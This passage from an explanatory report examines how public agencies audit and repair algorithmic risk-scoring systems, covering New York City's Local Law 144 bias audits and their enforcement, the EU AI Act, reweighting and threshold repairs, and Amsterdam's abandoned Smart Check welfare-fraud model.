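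Staff who know that a manager will read their written reasons may pick the safest item on the list instead of their real reason. As a check, a second reviewer can decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the original decision or the person's group. If the reviewer often disagrees with the original decisions for one group but seldom for another, the agency has a problem that the written reasons did not reveal.

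## Who does the audit and what the law requires

Even with good records, an audit needs an auditor who has no reason to overlook problems and someone who can make the agency respond to any that are found. Auditors differ in how independent they are, how much they can see and what they can compel.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | None | Everything, except what a vendor withholds | Full, if managers choose to use it |
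| A paid auditor | Partial, because the client chooses and pays | Whatever the client and vendor allow | None beyond the contract |
| A supervisory or data-protection authority | High | Legal power to demand records | Orders or fines, within its own field of law |
| A national audit office | High | Legal power to demand records | Usually recommendations only |
| Journalists and researchers | High | Requests, goodwill and luck | Publicity |

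DWP tested its own advances model, found a weakness with older claimants and decided for itself to keep using it. A paid auditor is more detached, but whoever pays can narrow the audit before it begins. In Barcelona, funding conditions limited Galdón-Clavell's audit to bias and fairness, so it listed privacy and governance as possible risks without measuring them.

Regulators can punish government agencies. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of data in the childcare benefits scandal. But a regulator may stop pursuing a case once the immediate problem is gone, as Sweden's did when the benefits agency withdrew its parental-benefit model.

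A national audit office can examine many systems at once. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. Only three met all its basic requirements, and the six that did not included the police system for forecasting burglaries. The Court of Audit is not a court of law and cannot order anyone to switch a system off.

Recommendations can take years to have an effect. In 2023 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, found that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State (2023). By August 2026 the city had only partly carried out his advice, as McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. DiNapoli also audited four state agencies, and BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* says they had no inventory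 of their AI systems, which is the first thing an auditor would ask for.

Journalists can publish what they like, but their audits depend on the data they can obtain. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's model received its training data by accident, after the city had stopped using the model. Different auditors can make up for each other's weaknesses. In Sweden, an inspectorate, reporters and the data protection authority each played a part before the agency dropped its model.

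### What New York City's hiring law requires

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) identifies New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and it applies to city agencies as well as private employers. It is the best available test of what happens when a law requires audits, though it doesn't cover fraud scores or bail.

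The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race and by the two combined. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law does not require tests by age or disability, so an audit that does only what the law requires would miss a disparity like the one DWP found among older claimants.

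The law also sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guide, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action if an audit suggests a disparate impact. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights handles those complaints.

The independence rules exclude anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. But the city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

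### How an employer can fall outside the law

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the city's test if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

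Two employers could buy the same software to score job applicants, but only one might have to audit it. The law requires an audit if the employer gives the score 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally between a written test and an interview, but not if it gives all three equal weight. The software might be equally biased against women at both companies, and applicants have no way of knowing which one must do an audit.

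Searches for people who haven't applied for a particular job are also exempt. DCWP gives the example of scanning a bank of CVs. New York would probably not require an audit of the database searches that produced Barcelona's unequal shortlists, or of the British government's tool for finding officials to fill senior vacancies.

To see how employers had responded, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent). These low numbers may not mean that most employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report somewhere obscure on the site. It might also have seen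 bad results and kept them to itself. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

Galdón-Clavell cites the study as finding that 5 percent of "covered employers" had posted audits, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The law allows a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 over a year. It doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, vacancy or applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with poor results could help plaintiffs bring one.

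### What the published audits contain

By November 2024 more audits had appeared. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for them, and *Auditing the Audits* analyses the 116 they found, which came from 44 reports by 11 auditors. About 2 percent of America's 500 largest companies had published an audit.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one selection rate ratio was below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that 96 percent of the ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If each ratio has a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially if it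 concerns a small group. It is a reason to investigate further, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

Every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit that compared only women with men would have found none of them.

Missing data make even the good results doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants advanced and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

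$$\frac{s}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose 45 of 100 Black applicants advanced, while the most successful group had a rate of 50 percent. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the 0.8 threshold. If another 30 applicants were of unknown race, the true ratio could be as low as 0.69 or as high as 1.15. Calculated this way, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is a worst case that assumes everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

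The range could be narrower, because the employer knows whether each of those 30 people advanced even though it does not know their race. If 15 of them advanced and the other group's rate stays at 50 percent, the ratio in the example must be between 0.78 and 1.04. The law requires employers to publish how many people's group is unknown, but not how many of those people advanced. Publishing the second number too would let readers judge the results much better, with almost no extra work for employers.

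New York also forbids auditors from inferring anyone's race or sex, which rules out the method that revealed the racial gap in American tax audits.

An employer with too little data of its own may use other employers' records or "test data", which the law does not define. Among the reports, 75 percent used real records and 16 percent used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people. Real records could mislead too, because auditors often pooled data from several companies. Gerchick and colleagues thought that four companies using tools from the vendor HireVue had probably posted results from the same analysis. Readers could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company named on the report.

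The measure for scoring tools compares how often each group scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for an auditing firm, argued in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the scores. For example, 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. The auditor should use the employer's own cut-off to compare the groups.

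### How the city enforced the law

DiNapoli's office reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective" in findings published in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who both work for a firm that carries out bias audits.

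The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had published its results. The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so it could not have examined any employer that had published nothing.

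Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the possible violations the comptroller had found. It argued that it had limited resources and that nothing suggested widespread non-compliance, but the second argument is weak because the department had hardly looked for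 violations.

The agency's approach may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, says that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new research division, and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. But Levine's priorities also include hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so investigators will have to divide their time between these and hiring software.

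A document on racial equity from the City of New York (2025) records that city agencies have no standard process for auditing their own hiring and no central place to publish their audits.

### The law elsewhere in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is broader than New York's law because it covers many systems that public bodies use for benefits, employment and policing. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, document how it works and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of these uses, the developer makes that assessment without an outside auditor.

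A public body that uses such a system must have trained staff oversee it, keep its logs and register it in an EU database, although the entries for policing and migration are not public. It must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, the assessment must describe how the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what the risks are and how people can get redress. The Act encourages public bodies to involve the affected groups only "where appropriate", so an agency could assess a fraud score without speaking to any claimants.

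Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have longer for systems already in use, because the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

European auditors can use discrimination law and data-protection law without waiting for the Act. Zuiderveen Borgesius identified these as the most relevant legal tools in 2018. He also warned against regulating AI in general, because a single set of rules can't suit such varied uses, and recommended rules for each sector. The EU chose a general law and has had to delay it while officials complete the standards and guidance that would make it specific.

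Under rules Canada introduced in 2019, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it launches an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers place the system on one of four levels, and higher levels require more safeguards, such as review by outside experts. The department fills in the questionnaire itself and must publish the result, but the study of Canada's AI register found few published assessments. The rules sensibly apply before a system affects anyone, but an assessment made that early can only predict how the system will treat different groups.

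In the United States, the federal government has moved away from this kind of audit. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to look for and reduce discrimination by their algorithms. The April 2025 replacement still requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects, but drops the explicit instruction on discrimination. It presumes that hiring tools are high-impact, and a system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Under the Office of Personnel Management's looser August 2026 memo, hiring tools will typically not count if a person independently reviews each candidate's record.

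In April 2025 President Trump also signed an executive order that told federal agencies to stop enforcing rules against disparate impact as far as the law allows. An order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still sue employers over disparate impact, and states can enforce their own laws. But federal officials now have little reason to act when an algorithm's selection rate ratio shows disparate impact.

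The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and cities as working out their own approaches because there is no comprehensive national law. Another of Trump's orders asked presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, but according to Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self Regulated on Federal Level*, Congress had not passed one.

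State rules are unsettled as well. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and argued over how much of it to keep, so an auditor there should check the current text. Illinois published draft rules on telling workers about the use of AI in employment decisions, but had postponed them by June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

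### The case for compulsory audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary disclosure produces so little information. When American vendors filled in forms about their products for local governments, more than half reported no performance results. New York's law has faults, but it made 116 audits public, and about half of them contained a disparity that warrants investigation.

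A legal duty can also change behaviour before anyone enforces it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants. The employers presumably went back to human recruiters, who may be just as biased, and no law requires audits of those recruiters.

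Critics object that such audits certify compliance without finding discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A tool's owner who can predict an audit's tests may also pass them without making the tool fair.

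Ragnedda and Ruiu think the problem starts earlier, when the agency chooses what the system should predict. An audit that begins after that choice "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". The hospital program that predicted costs is an example. Some auditors share this concern. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' own audits under the New York law, argues that a purely mathematical test of bias is not enough and treats checks on governance and risk as prerequisites for that test.

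These objections are strong against Local Law 144 but weaker against compulsory audits in general, because legislators could have avoided most of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator in a standard format, and that the regulator keep them all in one public place. That would stop companies from overwriting old results with new ones at the same web address, as some had done. A law could also require an employer to explain any ratio below 0.8 or correct its cause.

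A government can apply such a law to its own systems more easily than to private employers. It can require an audit of every system that scores people, no matter how much weight officials say they give the score, which would close the largest gap in New York's law. It can also have an audit office choose and pay the auditors, so that agencies cannot pick lenient ones.

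## Repairing, re-testing or withdrawing the system

An agency that finds bias in a model can change the model's features, label, training or threshold, or stop using it. Any of these changes can shift the harm to a different group, so the agency has to test the repaired system as carefully as the original. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, again after trying to repair it, and abandoned the model when the repair failed.

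### What an agency can change

Dropping a feature often achieves little because proxies for it remain, but it can help if the feature mainly reflects what officials did. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give the example of a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose two men each have two previous arrests, and one lives where the police patrol constantly while the other lives where they seldom go. The police are more likely to arrest the first man again, so using addresses improves predictions of arrests. But the second man probably committed more crimes before his second arrest, so he may be more likely to commit another. A model without addresses would predict arrests less well but might predict crime better.

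Developers can sometimes repair a biased model by adding a feature. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, mentions that long-term smoking and diabetes during pregnancy are important predictors of heart disease in women. A model that lacks these features will predict heart disease less accurately for women than for men, however carefully its developers handle the rest of the data.

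Changing the label a model is trained to predict can repair more than changing its features, as happened with the hospital program when measures of illness replaced its developers' measure of cost. It also raises few legal problems, since it doesn't treat people differently because of their group. The difficulty is usually finding the data. A court that cares about violence could train its model only on arrests for violent offences, but these are rare, so the model would have fewer cases to learn from. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would at least leave out drug arrests, which they consider too racially skewed to use.

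Setting a different threshold for each group is the most direct way to equalise flag rates or error rates. Suppose an agency flags everyone with a risk above 30 percent, then raises the threshold to 40 percent for group A and lowers it to 20 percent for group B. If 200 people in A with an average risk of 35 percent lose their flags and 200 people in B with an average risk of 25 percent gain them, staff do the same number of reviews, but these 200 reviews find 50 cases instead of 70. They also involve 150 honest people in B instead of 130 in A.

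This is also the repair most likely to break the law, because it treats two people with the same 35 percent risk differently purely because of their group, which Dutch law generally forbids. Weerts describes an exception for measures that favour women or ethnic minorities to reduce an actual disadvantage, if they are proportionate to that aim. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares separate thresholds to quotas and concludes that repairs of this kind are unlikely to survive legal scrutiny in the EU. EU directives permit countries to allow positive action but don't require it, so the scope for such repairs also varies by country.

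American law is unsettled on whether developers may use race when repairing a model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that using race to decide which other features belong in a model is not necessarily disparate treatment. They add that a repair should not count as affirmative action if it only removes bias the model added. Other lawyers are less confident because of recent Supreme Court decisions.

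A safer approach is to train many models and choose among them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who found that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which discriminate less than others. This matters in Europe too, because an agency that defends an unequal effect must show that no less intrusive means would achieve its aim, which is hard to do if an equally accurate and fairer model exists. The agency should test the model it chooses on new cases, because the fairest of fifty models on one set of data may have come out fairest by chance.

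### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of errors and save €2.4 million a year.

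Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. Its designers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what had raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

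The training data were 3,400 past investigations, which had both problems described earlier for enforcement records. The labels were staff judgments about whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population.

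The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. For Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results on several measures:

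| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Three of the measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that flags on Dutch applicants were less reliable. The percentages also give the base rate, or the share of each group that was worth investigating. If the same applicants make up 17.68 percent of the non-Dutch group and 43.88 percent of its blameless members, then about 40 percent of the group was blameless and 60 percent was worth investigating. For Dutch applicants the base rate is 47 percent. Both rates are so far above 7 percent that these applicants cannot have been typical.

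The city chose the second row as its measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but the measure counts a group's guilty members in the denominator. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of each whole group, its false positive rate would still have been 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent for Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have had good reason to object. (With base rates of only a few percent, the two measures would almost coincide.)

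### Reweighting, step by step

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more during training and others for less. The usual formula gives a case from group $g$ with label $y$ the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

For each combination of group and label, the calculation takes the number of people there would be if the two were unrelated and divides it by the number in the file. Suppose a file has 500 people with a Western nationality, 200 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 500 with a non-Western nationality, 300 of them with that label. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each of the four combinations would contain 250 people.

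| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 200 × 1.25 = 250 | 300 × 0.83 = 250 |
| Non-Western | 300 × 0.83 = 250 | 200 × 1.25 = 250 |

The developers then retrain the model. A mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 now adds about 50% more to the training error than the same mistake on a case with a weight of 0.83, so linking features common among non-Western applicants to the label reduces the error less than before. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. Reweighting is easier to defend in court than separate thresholds because the finished model does not need an applicant's nationality as an input, although the developers did use nationality to build it.

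Reweighting treats the whole difference between the groups' labels as an error. This offsets the bias if caseworkers had too readily labelled non-Western applicants as worth investigating, but it teaches the model something false if the difference was real. The effect is also hard to predict. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023), which includes tests on the COMPAS data, reports that the effect varied with the type of model, the protected characteristic and the measure of bias.

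Reweighting seemed to work on Amsterdam's test applications. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. The city's tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap, which the city had not checked for, grew after reweighting. The gap in the flags' reliability between Dutch and non-Dutch people also grew.

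A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes further than the impossibility proofs when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The repair for migrants harmed parents because of how the features overlapped in this data, not because any theorem made it unavoidable, and the developers could have looked for a version that avoided the harm.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against, for example, women with a migration background. The figures that the city gave Lighthouse Reports covered only one trait at a time, so nobody could use them to test this.

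### The pilot and the reversal

In 2023 the city used the model on real applications for about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry in the national register gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications and sent more people to investigators than before. These investigations were barely more likely to find a problem than those prompted by caseworkers. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

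The model probably raised too many flags because half of its training cases were worth investigating, which makes its scores too high for a population in which few cases are. If the true share is 7 percent and the two populations differ in no other way, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a risk of about 9 percent. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold.

A low threshold does not by itself explain why the bias reversed, and several things may have contributed:

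- Reweighting may have overcorrected. If some of the original difference between nationalities was real, the repaired model would underrate non-Western applicants and fill its list with others. But the same model had passed its test on the earlier applications, so something else must have changed as well.
- The applicants may have changed. The earlier applications date from the pandemic, when different people may have needed welfare, and the pilot took place more than a year after the last of them.
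- The judgments may have changed. Experts re-examined the test cases knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants, whereas the pilot involved real investigations. Staff may have drawn the line elsewhere, and the label was subjective to begin with.
- Some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.1. If it wrongly flagged twice as many of each, the gap would be just large enough to rule out chance at the usual level.

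The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody knows which of the same applicants they would have flagged. Among applications the model cleared, an error came to light only if a staff member happened to become suspicious. When the city later repeated parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some results differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain.

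An agency in this position can also score the new applications with the old version of the model. If both versions now favour the same groups, the applicants or the labels have probably changed. If only the repaired version does, the repair is the more likely cause.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, but he wanted about twelve more months to improve it. Statistically, he had a point, because at the pilot's pace a year would have brought in around 6,400 applications and cut the margin of error in the first example to 1.5 points. But real applicants would have borne the risk of discrimination during that year. The city could have avoided this by returning to its earlier method, in which the model scored applications and experts checked the flags without consequences for anyone. That would have taken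 a lot of staff time, and the project had already cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city government member responsible for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. This was reasonable, since the model had met neither of its aims. But the city's public record of the model is now misleading. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing procedure and judging applications better than staff. Another city considering a similar model would not learn from the entry that the pilot contradicted both claims.

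### The procedure the model replaced

Before the pilot, Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way as the model, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The original model had shown the opposite pattern, but the repaired model showed the same pattern as the caseworkers in the pilot. When the city dropped the model, it returned to a procedure that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

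*Aequitas* (2018), which introduced a toolkit for measuring bias, describes a model for identifying HIV patients who needed extra attention. The model had some bias, but less than the experts' rule of thumb it was meant to replace, and it performed 20 to 50 percent better. An audit of the model alone would have given the clinic a reason to keep the worse procedure.

The best-known argument of this kind, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), concerns bail. Using records from New York City, Jon Kleinberg and four other researchers argued that courts which followed predicted risk could detain fewer people without an increase in crime and reduce racial disparity in detention. They compared lenient and strict judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, and simulated a system in which the algorithm's ranking decided who stayed in jail. In Kentucky, where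 judges could ignore the algorithm's recommendation, the racial gap grew. The simulation shows that a model could improve on judges' decisions, but an agency would still have to find out whether its own staff make better decisions when they use its model.

A comparison between the algorithm and human caseworkers should use the same cases and the same measure, and it should include the consequences of being flagged. Caseworkers who wrongly flag women 20 percent more often than men but investigate few people may do less harm than a model that wrongly flags both equally often but leads to twice as many investigations.

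### What fairness costs in accuracy

Opponents of repairs often warn that a fairer model will be less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested this by training models on data about people with COMPAS scores. When they required the models to flag Black and other defendants at the same rate, accuracy fell from 76 to 52.5 percent for Black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for the others. When they instead required equal error rates, accuracy fell from 74 to 69 percent for Black defendants and rose slightly for the others.

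These figures measure how often the models agreed with COMPAS's own classification, because the data did not record who reoffended. A drop could mean only that the models had stopped copying COMPAS's mistakes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore also compared the predictions with later arrests. The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, so it is clearer to count people. The test covered 1,244 defendants, of whom 441 had a new arrest:

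| Model | Flagged as high risk | Flagged, no new arrest | Flagged, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before requiring equal flag rates | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| After requiring equal flag rates | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Before requiring equal error rates | 431 | 141 | 290 |
| After requiring equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 180 |

The first repair made the groups equal by flagging almost nobody. A court might prefer that result, but it could get it without a model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that, because arrests do not match crimes, a repair does not reduce safety as long as it corrects for no more than the racial bias in the arrest data. The condition is sensible, but the first repair seems to fail it. Correct flags also fell among defendants who were not Black, from 55 to 8, and a bias against Black people in arrests cannot explain that drop.

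The second repair supports them better. Overall accuracy, measured against new arrests, fell by less than one percentage point, from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. Among people with no new arrest, the share wrongly flagged fell from 27 to 8 percent for Black defendants and from 10 to 3 percent for others, narrowing the gap from 17 percentage points to 5. The model also missed 110 more people who were later arrested. The accuracy figure barely reflects these misses because 102 fewer people were wrongly flagged. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a court weighs a needless detention against a new offence.

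How much a repair worsens the system's performance depends heavily on what the agency tries to equalise and on how many people it still flags afterwards. An agency that reports this loss should give the number of correct and wrong flags for each group before and after the repair, since a single accuracy figure can make a drastic change look harmless.

### Monitoring after launch

Amsterdam promised in its register entry to monitor the model closely, and it found the reversal within months. If the city had relied only on the test that the repaired model passed, it would have continued to believe the bias was gone. Re-testing is necessary even if nobody alters the system, because the people it scores and the staff who use it can change. In Barcelona, the gap between women and men on shortlists narrowed over five years without any known reform.

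An agency should set up its monitoring before launch. It needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases as carefully as the flagged ones, or it will never see whom the model misses. It should also decide how large a gap would trigger a review and how many cases it needs to detect a gap of that size. A monthly report on 500 applications would raise false alarms and miss real problems. The agency should also test groups that the repair did not target, since Amsterdam's repair for nationality made things worse for parents. Somebody must have the authority to switch the system off. Groot Wassink used that authority, but courts had to stop the Dutch SyRI system. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites a United Nations expert who called the SyRI ruling one of the first anywhere to halt a digital welfare system on human-rights grounds.

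No result on a fairness measure proves that a system is lawful, and Weerts stresses that a number cannot replace a court's judgment about whether an unequal effect is justified. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an April 2026 interview, she also criticises developers who simply add an equality requirement to a model, because there are "a billion ways" to satisfy it. For example, a city could equalise investigations of men and women by picking extra women at random, which would help nobody.

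### Repair or prohibition

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security rather than try to repair it. Risk profiling here means any calculation of how likely people are to break a rule. For other fields, the report recommends safeguards such as transparency and a right to redress.

Amnesty argues that technical repairs cannot remove the bias, because it comes from the society and institutions that produced the data. It also argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of fraud, so agencies predict whatever substitute measure their records contain. Amnesty objects in principle to investigating someone for resembling past offenders when nothing in that person's own conduct suggests fraud. It also finds very little published evidence that these systems work.

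Amsterdam's experience supports much of this. The city consulted experts, published its model's features, tested for bias and corrected the bias it found, but the model still failed. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty's point about evidence also applies to Rotterdam's model, which did little better than chance, and to DWP's, which saved less than £5 million in three years.

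Biased data is a weaker argument against algorithms than it looks, because caseworkers learn from the same past cases. They also judge people by resemblance, usually without leaving a record that anyone can audit. An agency could avoid profiling by checking applications at random, but far more honest people would then face checks. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would uncover about 30 frauds and subject about 970 honest applicants to checks. Amsterdam's caseworkers, by contrast, were right in nearly half of the cases they sent on, though that figure includes mistakes as well as fraud. Until 2007 the city treated applicants equally by visiting every applicant's home, but this intruded on all of them.

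Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks a carefully built system should be possible in some cases. She doubts that it would often be worth the cost of development, maintenance and the experts an agency needs. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations have written a voluntary guideline for agencies that want to try. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews such systems, would permit profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

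The case for a ban is strongest where a flag leads to a home visit or a criminal inquiry and the label is a caseworker's opinion, because applicants then bear a heavy burden on weak evidence. The case is weaker where a flag means a short delay, random checks reveal the true error rates and the model clearly outperforms the staff it would replace. An agency that cannot show those things has no good reason to keep repairing its model. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead use the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake would then usually mean that somebody received an unnecessary letter, although an auditor would still need to check which groups the model failed to find.
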